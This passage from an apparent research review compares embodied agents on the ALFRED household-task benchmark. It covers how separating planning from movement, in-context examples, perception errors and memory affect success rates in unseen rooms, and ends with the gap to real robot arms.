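| HLSM | 29.6 | 18.3 |
| FILM | 24.6 | 20.1 |
| HELPER-X | 28.2 | 35.4 |

E.T., which predicts actions directly from text and images, is the best of these agents in familiar rooms, but its success rate falls by more than half in new ones. The other agents' rates fall far less, and HELPER-X's rises. Separating planning from movement, together with building a map, seems to remove much of the dependence on familiar rooms. HELPER-X needed only seven ALFRED examples for its planner, whereas versions of FILM and HLSM with planners retrained on 100 demonstrations completed no tasks in unseen rooms.

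Those few examples still affect performance. When the researchers gave HELPER-X's predecessor, HELPER, examples and prompts from TEACh, a benchmark based on household dialogues, its success rate in ALFRED's unseen rooms fell from 34.4% to 27.5%. The skills and simulator were the same, so the planner must have depended partly on examples that matched the task. It may adapt the nearest example when a request is unusual, much as an instruction-keyed lookup retrieves the nearest movement, but the experiment doesn't test this.

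The plan can also leave out details that the movement program needs. FILM goes to the nearest object of the right class, so the position is lost when the plan reduces "the mug on the left" to "Mug". ALFRED hides this loss because it accepts any mug. DialFRED, a related benchmark in which the agent can ask questions, requires a specific object. One version of HELPER-X succeeded there in 16.5% of episodes without asking questions and in 19.0% when it could ask about details such as an object's location or appearance.

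Many of the remaining failures come from perception. The agent in *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to divide the task into subgoals and then choose skills to carry them out. It completed 35.9% of validation tasks in unseen rooms. With perfect information about depth and object outlines, it completed 59.4%, which eliminated more than a third of its failures. Removing the planner had a much smaller effect, lowering success from 35.9% to 30.6%.

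It is also hard to tell from the breakdown of OPEx's failures how many planning errors remain. OPEx couldn't find the target object in 27% of its failures, and the object was in a closed container in another 12%. The corresponding shares for FILM were 26% and 16%, and another quarter of its failures came from misread instructions. The OPEx breakdown has no category for misread instructions, because OPEx's plans don't follow templates that could be marked right or wrong. Such errors may be among the 38% of OPEx's failures that the researchers label "others", a category that makes up 14% of FILM's failures.

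In long tasks, an agent must also remember what has already happened. *AgentSpec* compares interchangeable memory and reasoning modules for language-model agents and finds that both affect performance on ALFRED, though the best combination depends on the underlying model. The evaluations of HELPER-X and OPEx on ALFRED use its standard tasks, so they don't show whether these planners would follow an unusual instruction, such as the extra walk back in ALFRED-L.

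Separation is easier in ALFRED than on a real robot because the simulator handles grasping. A robot arm would need learned skills, which can have shortcuts of their own. Corona and colleagues' modular agent and Wu and colleagues' planning version of π0 both sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

Getting the arm to the right object may not be enough either. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where the target had moved more than 30 centimetres, Zhang and colleagues replaced PSG's estimate of the direction to the target with the true direction. π0.5 then reached the target in 81% of episodes but completed the task in only 18%.
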